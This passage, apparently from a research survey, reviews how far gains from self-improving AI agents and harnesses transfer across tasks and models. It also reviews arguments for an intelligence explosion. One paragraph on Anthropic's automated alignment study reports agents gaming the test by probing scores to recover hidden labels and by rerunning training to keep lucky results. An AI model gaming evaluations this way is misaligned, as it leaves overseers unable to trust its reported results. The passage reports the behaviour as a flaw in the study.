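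A harness can do well in several domains even if the changes made for one don't help in another. In *Evo-Bench*, models tuned a single harness for search, office work and general assistance, and the final test used 448 held-out tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 32.8 points in search, 11.0 in general tasks and 3.2 in office work. The original harness had no web search tools, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some, but these are little help with spreadsheets. It also added a router that gives each kind of task its own instructions and tools, so the harness is effectively several specialised ones combined. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* discourages such specialisation by drawing each training batch from five benchmarks in different domains, so that an edit has to work for all of them.

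*RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between domains that are further apart. Four self-improving systems practised on data from physics, chemistry, earth and space science, or the life sciences. In some runs they practised on all four fields together, and in others only on smaller exercises in data analysis. The 24 resulting agents then built models of new data sets from all four fields, and half did worse overall than before they practised.

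Practice in one science sometimes improved results in others without measurably improving results in the science practised. It may have taught general habits of data analysis, but with only five test tasks per science, chance is at least as good an explanation. Xu and colleagues also measure gains by averaging the percentage change on each task, which adds to the uncertainty. Suppose one task rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and four others fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The average change is +24 per cent, although four of the five tasks got worse and the mean score fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Xu and colleagues report cases in which an agent gained overall but got worse on most tasks. So there is reasonable evidence that gains partly carry over to related work, but very little that they carry over to distant fields.

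### Other models

A developer can use a tuned harness unchanged with another model, but whether it helps depends on whether that model has the problems the edits correct. For example, an instruction to write the output file early only helps models that tend to forget the file, as MiniMax M2.5 did in *Self-Harness*.

In the experiments so far, part of the gain usually remains when a harness tuned with one model is used with another. Wu and colleagues tuned a harness with DeepSeek V4 Flash that raised that model's score on command-line tasks by 4.9 points, MiniMax 2.5's by 3.4 and GLM-5.2's by 2.3. Xia and colleagues tuned one with Gemini 3.5 Flash that raised that model's score by 14.1 points. With the same harness, the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 11.2 to 14.6 per cent, or about three more successes on a benchmark of 89 tasks.

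Srikanth and colleagues improved a research agent using Gemini 3 Flash, then tested its first and last versions with that model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems, the last version did better with all three models. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the gains were smaller, and Fable 5, the strongest model there, gained nothing beyond the margin of error.

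Gao and colleagues report the most consistent results. In their study, skills drawn from the records of Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 helped three other models in all 24 combinations. Advice about a task may transfer between models better than corrections to one model's habits, though these skills also had an advantage because a person chose where to apply them.

*Evo-Bench* also describes its harnesses as transferable, but its experiment tuned a new harness for each model instead of moving one between them. The results show that the tuning process works with several models. However, when Qwen3.7-Max tuned a harness for GLM-5.2, the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, even though the overall score rose.

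### From a small experiment to a production model

Researchers prefer to experiment on small models because they take less compute to train, and hope that what works on them will also work on large ones. An Anthropic study from April 2026 tested whether this was true of methods that AI agents had invented. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details.

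The agents worked on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems stronger than themselves. As a stand-in, researchers let a small model supervise a larger one. The small model labels examples, making mistakes, and the larger model trains on those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

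$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

where s is the larger model's score after this training, s_weak is the small model's score, and s_strong is what the larger model scores after training on correct labels. If the small model scores 60 and the larger one could reach 80, a result of 64.6 recovers 23 per cent of the gap and a result of 79.4 recovers 97 per cent.

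The supervisor in the study had half a billion weights and the larger model had four billion. The models' task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23 per cent of the gap. They then gave the same problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each agent could write code, train models, read the others' findings and submit predictions for scoring. The researchers gave each agent a different rough direction, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. After five days, or 800 hours of agents' work, the agents' best method recovered 97 per cent of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

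The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They started with the code for the researchers' own methods, and they could ask for scores on the test data as often as they liked. Some cheated by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept the result that scored highest by luck. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the test was no longer independent because agents had consulted its scores for 800 hours.

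The more trustworthy figures come from two data sets that the researchers kept out of this search. In these, a model judges whether solutions to maths or programming problems are correct. The researchers could adjust a method's settings for the new data but not the method itself. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in programming, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. Another method recovered 75 per cent in maths but made the programming results worse. It relied on the larger model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

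Finally, the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe one that had recovered 78 per cent of the gap in the original experiment, so the 97 per cent method may never have been tested this way. The method works only if the untrained model has clear preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped. A single test of one method is too little to show that such methods fail at scale, though it gives no evidence that they succeed.

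In a follow-up published in August, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks that measure failures such as deception. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is encouraging, though the larger research model was still not a production system. AlphaEvolve's saving in Gemini's training time held up in production, but its search had timed candidates on the real kernel, so its tests were already close to production use.

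People also did much of the work in the April study. They chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which Anthropic says most alignment problems lack. They built the data sets, removed patterns that the agents could exploit, and checked the results for cheating.

### When general ability raises a narrow skill

Gains can also carry over the other way, from general ability to a particular skill. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

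The new model gained 48 points over the old one without the material and would have gained 57.5 with it, so most of the improvement did not depend on that material. The obvious explanation is that breaking into a system draws on programming, the ability to carry out long tasks and the ability to learn from errors, all of which improved for other reasons. But the model may also have learned from relevant text that the filter missed, or from ordinary text on fixing security flaws, which also explains how the flaws work. Removing the material still doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

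If other skills behave like this one, a new general model will often, but not always, improve performance on a narrow task more than a specialised loop does. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with Srikanth and colleagues' improved harness scored 1,858, while the stronger Fable 5 with the original harness scored 1,796 on the same budget. The difference is just under two standard errors.

### Amdahl's law

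A gain that transfers nowhere can still speed up a larger process that contains the improved task. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the whole is about 3.6 times as fast. If 80 per cent of the work becomes instantaneous, the remaining 20 per cent still takes as long as before, so the whole is at most five times as fast.

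Consider a hypothetical company that needs 50 weeks to develop a new model, with one stage following another. The table gives the weeks for each stage today and after three possible improvements:

| Stage | Today | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding instantaneous | Coding 10 times and testing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Writing and debugging code | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
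| Waiting for experiments and training runs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Testing the finished model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 32 | 30 | 27 |

Making coding ten times as fast makes development only about 1.6 times as fast. After that, a perfect coding agent would save only two more weeks, while a modest improvement in testing would save five. So a gain that spreads even weakly to a second stage can speed up AI development more than any further progress in the first.

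The law assumes that the work stays the same, but it may change. When code takes less effort to write, the company might write more efficient training software and so shorten the wait for experiments, or it might run small experiments that nobody had time to set up before. It might also produce more code than its testers can check. In the April study, the agents took over the search for methods, but people still had to design the scoring and catch the cheating. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the design of evaluations to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

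## Whether an improved system is better at improving

Amdahl's law gives the effect of a single speed-up. Good's argument depends on a series of speed-ups, each making the next easier to find, so the improver has to get better too. A series of better and better agents does not show that the improver is improving, because an improver that never changes can also produce one.

### A fair test of two improvers

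Suppose an improver raises an agent's score from 40 to 50 per cent in one round and from 50 to 56 in the next. The system then rewrites the improver, and the new version raises the score from 56 to 61. This gain of five points is the smallest so far, but it doesn't show that the new improver is worse, because the easy faults had already been fixed. The old improver might have gained only two points from 56. To compare the two, someone also has to run the old improver on the agent that scored 56.

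If G(I, X, B) is the gain on held-out tasks when improver I works on system X with budget B, the advantage of the new improver is

$$D = G(I_{\text{new}}, X, B) - G(I_{\text{old}}, X, B)$$

with the same X and the same B on both sides. Liu and colleagues recommend this design, and warn that giving both improvers the same number of candidates does not guarantee the same cost. An improver that reads long records before each proposal can use far more tokens per candidate.

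The test is slow because each G comes from a whole search, which can take days, and searches have to be repeated because their results vary. If two improvers are equally good and each runs three times, all three runs of the new one will beat all three of the old one by chance in one test out of 20, on average. With five runs each, this falls to one in 252.

### Programs that edit themselves

STOP, from 2023, directly tested whether an improved program is better at improving other programs. It starts with an improver, a short program that prompts a language model for several better versions of a given program and returns the one that scores highest. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and scores each new version by how well it improves other programs. The rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4, but repeated rewriting made it worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

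Later systems mostly measured the agent instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of altered copies. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A model reads that agent's code, the record of a task it attempted and the test results, and proposes one improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code, and the system tests and stores the new version. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this process raised the score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

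In *ADAS*-style searches, a meta-agent improves a target agent but never itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) therefore does not count ADAS as self-improving, and describes an agent that edits its own full codebase. Getting better at programming tasks should also help such an agent edit itself. This assumption is reasonable, but a higher Polyglot score doesn't test it. Zhang and colleagues add that the assumption fails in other fields, since an agent that learns to write better poetry has not learned to change its own code. The step that decides what to improve also stays fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

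Work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine showed that an agent's score can diverge from the success of its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50 per cent and its descendants average 48, while agent B scores 45 and its descendants average 55. A search that selects agents by score will build on A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects them by how well their descendants do, so it would favour B. But Liu and colleagues point out that such estimates depend on the search that produced the descendants. B's descendants may have done better because the model happened to try better edits, and only a controlled comparison can rule that out.

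### Moving an improver to a new field

A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues began with a simple meta agent whose only instruction was to modify any part of the codebase. They let the program evolve for 100 rounds on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot.

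The best agents predicted 71 per cent of the decisions correctly and scored 0.372 on the robot task. When the original meta agent did all the editing, the figures were 0 per cent and 0.213. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59 per cent and 0.348, and the difference between its results and those of the best agents was not statistically significant. The self-edited improver was therefore much better than the crude original, but not clearly better than one that people had tailored to the tasks.

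To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k:

$$\text{imp@}k = s(A^{*}) - s(A)$$

Here A is the starting task agent and s is the score on test tasks. A meta agent generates up to k successors, and A\* is the one that scores best on separate validation tasks. The meta agent is frozen during this test and cannot edit itself, so the result depends on how good it already is.

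They took evolved hyperagents from five runs and gave them a new job, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, with k = 50. They also transferred each part on its own:

| Carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0, 0, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
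| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows come close to the ideal test because they differ only in the improver. Every run with an evolved meta agent beat every run with the original one, in a field that neither had worked in before. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same transfer test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the hyperagents' success to general record-keeping habits. The evolved meta agents logged each version's score and kept notes for later rounds. In one note, a meta agent wrote that one version was accurate but rejected too many papers, that another was better balanced, and that the next should combine the two.

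The size of the gain is misleading, however. The starting task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so an improver could raise the score a great deal just by fixing the format. The original meta agent usually failed to fix it in 50 attempts, which makes it a weak baseline. The test therefore provides little evidence about which improver would do more for an agent that already works.

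The gap also narrowed in a longer experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on the marking task for 200 rounds and let the meta agents keep editing themselves. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610. Chance could explain that difference, so there is no good evidence that the evolved improvers' head start led to a better final result.

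### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is a larger experiment with a more capable starting point. AIDE is a research agent that takes a piece of code and a numerical measure of success, and edits the code repeatedly to raise the score. Srikanth and colleagues nested two such agents. The inner agent works on machine-learning problems, optimisation puzzles and the design of harnesses, with a fixed budget in dollars for each task. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent can see only a public score for its solutions, and the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average hidden score

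$$\frac{h_1(a) + h_2(a) + \dots + h_T(a)}{T}$$

where T is the number of tasks and hₜ(a) is the score of agent a's solution to task t on data the agent never saw.

The inner agent began as AIDE₀, a stripped-down version of AIDE, and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent was the production version, which Weco's staff had developed over two years, and ran on Claude Opus 4.7. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The inner agent's hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the human-tuned production agent scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

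Some of this rise will be luck, because the loop chose versions by these same scores. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested two of the new agents, named after the steps that produced them, on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. The ranges are one standard error:

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
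| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-tuned agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

AIDE₈₅ clearly beat AIDE₀ on the two machine-learning benchmarks, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and on the optimisation problems of ALE-Bench. Its lead over the human-tuned agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench the lead is about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are level. WeatherBench 2 is the most interesting case because the run had included no similar task. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, and both new agents found nearly the same solution in all three attempts. The other two agents found a comparable one at most once. This result comes from only one task, with three attempts per agent.

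The changes are sensible engineering. AIDE₀ always builds on its best solution so far. AIDE₈₅ sorts its attempts into five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites, and divides its effort between strategies that have scored well and those it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution under a different strategy. AIDE₀ sends the model the full history of its attempts each time, while AIDE₈₅ sends a short summary. By the end of a run, this made its prompts about seven times shorter on MLE-Bench and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench, which left money for more attempts. One added rule, meant to guard against lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent picked in the tests.

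Hidden scoring seems to have mattered, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a score had beaten the current agent on the public scores.

Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's summary of an earlier announcement by Weco, presents the result as eight days of autonomous work beating two years of expert tuning. That comparison is unfair to the experts, because the outer agent, which did the rewriting, was the one they had spent those two years tuning. The human-tuned agent also did no better than AIDE₀ on ALE-Bench, so Weco's staff had not improved its performance on problems of this kind in that time. A production agent has to meet other demands as well, and Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered agents are complex, hard to interpret and harder to deploy. The run does show that an automatic loop can find improvements to a research agent that carry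 over to new tasks.

### The direct test of two research agents

The outer agent never changed during those eight days. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. The loop is not recursive under Liu and colleagues' stricter definition, because none of the new agents took over the editing.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test", in which they moved AIDE₄₇ to the outer loop and had it rewrite AIDE₄₇ itself. They compared three 50-step runs of this kind with three in which the human-tuned agent rewrote AIDE₄₇. The average hidden score ended at 0.780 when AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting and at 0.782 when the human-tuned agent did. The runs with AIDE₄₇ came near their final score after roughly 20 steps, and those with the human-tuned agent after roughly 40. This would be a real advantage if more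 runs confirmed it, but with only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive.

AIDE₄₇ had outscored the human-tuned agent on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, so in this case the better agent was not detectably a better improver. But the test was unlikely to detect a difference in the final scores. Both averages are close to 0.778, where the main run had ended, and few improvements may have remained for either agent to find.

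The test also has no runs with AIDE₀ as the outer agent. If AIDE₀ is a poor improver, the five rewrites that led to AIDE₄₇ raised its skill at improving to the level of a human-tuned system, which would be strong evidence of recursion. If AIDE₀ would also have reached 0.78, the rewrites made no difference to that skill. More runs could settle this, but every step requires testing a new agent several times on every task, and Srikanth and colleagues say the cost was prohibitive. According to Noqta, Weco wrote in July that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

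### An updated improver in MetaRSI-v1

The clearest positive result comes from Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI-v1. The system can make training data from a model's own attempts, edit the harness, or train the weights. A scheduler chooses which operation to run next and can also rewrite the policies each operation uses to diagnose failures and propose changes. The work is divided into terms with equal budgets, and after each term a further layer reviews what happened and revises the scheduler. In the main experiment, the model being improved, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, filled all these roles, so it had no help from a stronger model.

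In the first term, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 10.9 points, from 40.0 to 50.9. The benchmarks cover command-line tasks, software repair, science questions and competition mathematics. For the second term, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and the same final tests. They then continued both for three more terms:

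| Gain in average score (points) | Original improver | Updated improver |
|---|---|---|
| Term 1, before the split | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| All five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The second term is the controlled comparison, because both improvers started from the same system and their copies differed after that. In later terms the updated improver had the harder job, since its copy was already better, but it still made larger gains. Its changes also lasted longer, with 68 per cent of its accepted changes to the policies still in use after one more term, compared with 38 per cent of the original improver's.

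The 2.3-point advantage in the second term is an average over five runs and four benchmarks, and it appears on all four. It is largest in mathematics, at 3.3 points, but that benchmark has only 60 problems, so the difference is two more correct answers. Without the spread between runs, it is hard to tell how reliable such a difference is. The improver had also worked on the same kinds of task in the first term, so it may have learned what works on these benchmarks rather than how to improve systems in general. The hyperagents passed a harder test of generality, because their improvers had to work in an unfamiliar field.

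### Why recursion has not meant acceleration

If the result holds, MetaRSI-v1 is recursive in the sense that matters for Good's argument, because the system's work on its own improver led to larger gains later. But acceleration would require each term to gain more than the one before it, and the gains fell from 10.9 points to 7.2 and eventually to 1.4.

As with AlphaGo Zero, the improver got better but the remaining improvements got harder to find. The experiment allows a rough separation of the two effects:

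$$\frac{7.2}{10.9} = \frac{4.9}{10.9}\times\frac{7.2}{4.9} \approx 0.45 \times 1.47 = 0.66$$

The original improver gained only 45 per cent as much in the second term as in the first, although it had not changed, because the problems had become harder. The updated improver gained 1.47 times as much as the original from the same start, so it was better at improving. But to match the first term's gain of 10.9 points, it would have had to gain about 2.2 times as much as the original. Growth accelerates only if the improver gets better faster than the problems get harder, which did not happen here.

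Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains in points must eventually shrink, even for a system whose ability is growing at an accelerating rate. Measuring the share of remaining failures that each term removes partly avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues also let six leading models improve their own harnesses over three terms on Terminal-Bench, where their average score started at 80.0 per cent and rose by 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points. The first term therefore removed about 37 per cent of the failures, the second 22 per cent of those that remained, and the third 12 per cent. Progress slowed by this measure too, though the last failures may be on unusually hard or faulty tasks.

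Tan and colleagues explain this more generally by describing such a system as a "closed amplifier", which makes better use of the model's existing abilities but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. On this view, the gains were bound to run out unless new information came from outside, however good the improver became. The hyperagents may have reached a similar limit on the marking task, where 200 rounds led to about the same score as 50.

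### Uncounted costs and fixed parts

The matched budgets in these comparisons do not cover the cost of producing the better improver:

| System | Runs per improver | Cost outside the matched budget | Parts that stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 5 | The earlier runs that produced the meta agents | The model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing which agents to build on |
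| AIDE² | 3 | The main run up to step 47, and the human tuning of the rival agent | The models, the tasks, the hidden scoring and the rule for accepting rewrites |
| MetaRSI-v1 | 5 | The updates to the improver, which have their own budget | The final tests, the scoring and the rule for releasing a new version |

The published token counts for the hyperagents allow a rough estimate of when an evolved improver saves tokens. The earlier 100-round run that produced the improver used about 84 million tokens. At the same rates, the 50-round search that tested it on the marking task would use about 22 million, or just over a quarter as many. A 200-round run from scratch, which reached a similar score, would use about 88 million. For a single new job, evolving and using the improver would therefore take more tokens than starting from scratch, at 106 million compared with 88 million. For two such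 jobs it would take fewer, at 128 million compared with 176 million. The real break-even point could be later, because the runs from scratch may have reached their final score well before round 200.

Tan and colleagues count the resources used to update the improver, but separately. In a stricter test, the original improver would use those extra resources to work on the system directly. If the system then also gained 7.2 points in the second term, updating the improver would have been no better than searching for longer.

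The fixed scoring guards against gaming the evaluator, but it also means people still decided what counted as an improvement in all three experiments.

Getting a better model may be the most important way for an improver to get better, and experiments that keep the model fixed leave it out. The hyperagents and AIDE² changed only code and instructions. MetaRSI-v1 did train its model, but the second-term comparison started both improvers from the same weights, so it measures the effect of better policies and not of a better model. Ursekar and colleagues compared successive model releases at tuning harnesses, and their results are evidence that better models make better improvers. But those models came from companies with large research staffs, new data and growing amounts of computing power, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement AI systems could have produced by themselves.

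## The argument for an intelligence explosion

MetaRSI-v1's improver got better, but its gains shrank from one term to the next. The argument for an intelligence explosion is about far more capable systems, which could redesign any part of an AI system. Its supporters expect the gains to stay large for many generations. Since 1965, philosophers and economists have restated the argument more precisely, which makes it easier to see where it could fail.

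### Good's version

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often leave out this condition.

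Much of the argument depends on the definition. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at engineering. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, and whether each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

Good believed that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, doubling the cost would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. He also considered a machine that refuses to design its own replacement, and answered that it could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He did not say in either remark how large the later gains would be.

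### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
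2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A war or a ban could stop them.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. The strongest objection is that the brain may depend on non-physical processes that no machine can reproduce, but Chalmers finds little evidence for them. He also judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

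The second premise depends on whether the method people first use to create AI can be extended to create greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain more accurately also stops helping at some point. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the algorithm or training for longer, and they have repeatedly made today's models more capable this way. Extending the method would not help if human intelligence were already at or near the upper limit, but it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached that limit.

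The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. The first AI+ is better than its makers at designing AI, so it can design a better system than they could. Since they designed the AI+, it can design a system better than itself. This reasoning establishes only one further improvement, of unknown size. To show that the improvements continue, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, his name for the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

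The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 1.1 times as intelligent as the last, that takes 49 generations.

### If intelligence is not a single quantity

The phrase "1.1 times as intelligent" makes sense only if intelligence can be measured. Many researchers deny that intelligence is a single property, and even those who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent may disagree on how much more intelligent it is.

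Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess ratings. The Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on the logarithm of that scale, so he restricts it to scales that match people's intuitive judgements reasonably well.

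Chalmers's main reply is to replace the word "intelligence" with two specific capacities, G and H. G, for which he suggests programming ability, has to amplify itself, so that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with more G. H can be anything people care about, such as scientific reasoning, as long as it rises when G rises far enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both capacities should explode.

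This fixes the logic, but whether G and H rise together is now a factual question, and the answer may differ between abilities. AlphaGo Zero used its skill at Go to improve that same skill, and gained no other ability in the process. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently became better at hacking as its general abilities improved.

### Whether designing AI is one skill

Besides programming, AI researchers choose questions, design evaluations and decide which results to trust. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that the part of research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a fixed set of text, but users do not always find a model with lower error more productive. The best human researchers make many ideas work together across many measures at once. Lambert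 estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things.

During Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people had similarly high hopes for automated machine learning, but it never changed his own work. He expects language models to have a larger effect, but not to replace top researchers soon.

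This objection doesn't apply to Good's machine, which by definition surpasses people at every part of the job. Chalmers can also let G stand for a bundle of skills, as long as they rise together in some type of system. The objection therefore applies mainly to how a narrow loop could lead to such a machine. By Amdahl's law, the skills that improve least would increasingly limit the pace of research, which would delay an explosion until they improved. An explosion would be prevented altogether only if some indispensable skill stopped improving. Lambert gives writing as an example of an ability that has levelled off, because people's preferences conflict, but he thinks AI research has a much higher ceiling.

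### When improvements get harder to find

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to the proportionality thesis. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to an increase of 5 per cent in the next generation, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. Three simple series show how much depends on the pattern of gains. Each starts at a level of 100:

| Gain in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
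|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, then half the previous gain | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 119.4 | 119.98 |
| 10 per cent every time | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 161.1 | 259.4 |
| 10 per cent, 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on | 110 | 132 | 171.6 | 360.4 | 6,704 |

Three systems can be at the same level after the first round of improvement and then grow differently. If each gain is half the previous one, the system improves every round but never passes 120. Equal percentage gains produce exponential growth, and rising percentage gains produce growth faster than any exponential.

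Gains that shrink every round can still add up without limit, as they do when round n adds 10/n points (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on). But doubling the starting level would take more than 12,000 rounds, so the lack of a limit makes little practical difference unless the rounds become extremely short.

The halving pattern can arise even if each system is much better than its makers. Suppose the work needed to design a system grows with the square of its intelligence, and that a human team with intelligence 1 can design a system with intelligence 2 in a year. The new system does twice as much work in a year as the team did, which is enough to design a successor with intelligence 2.83, or √2 times its own. The next systems reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the series never passes 4.

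Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects. He argues that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale of all possible minds, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. He therefore expects a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities to lead to a next increase of well over 10 per cent. But Turing is an extreme case, picked because he succeeded, and the comparison doesn't show that someone slightly cleverer than him would have found the next invention just as easy. Chalmers's stronger reply is that if the machines also get much faster, they can have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even while their gains in intelligence shrink.

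### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the question as one about investment. For him, the key issue is how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting its improved abilities in improving itself.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on a number k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. Below 1, the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. For AI, Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

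| Return on reinvested intelligence | Argument for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Easy discoveries run out, and each further gain takes exponentially more computing | A fizzle |
| Slightly above 1 | The world economy has reinvested its discoveries for decades and grown roughly exponentially | Steady growth, faster than today's |
| Far above 1 | People could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, but an AI could | An explosion |

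In the extreme case of a fizzle, the AI's improvement is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. If 1,000 units of work improve the AI by 3 units, and those 3 are added to the next round of work, then 1,003 units of work improve it by 3.001. After that, the improvement per round barely changes.

Yudkowsky defends the possibility of an intelligence explosion by arguing that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each large gain in mental ability. For example, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but evolution and engineering work so differently that engineers may struggle to make gains that came easily through evolution.

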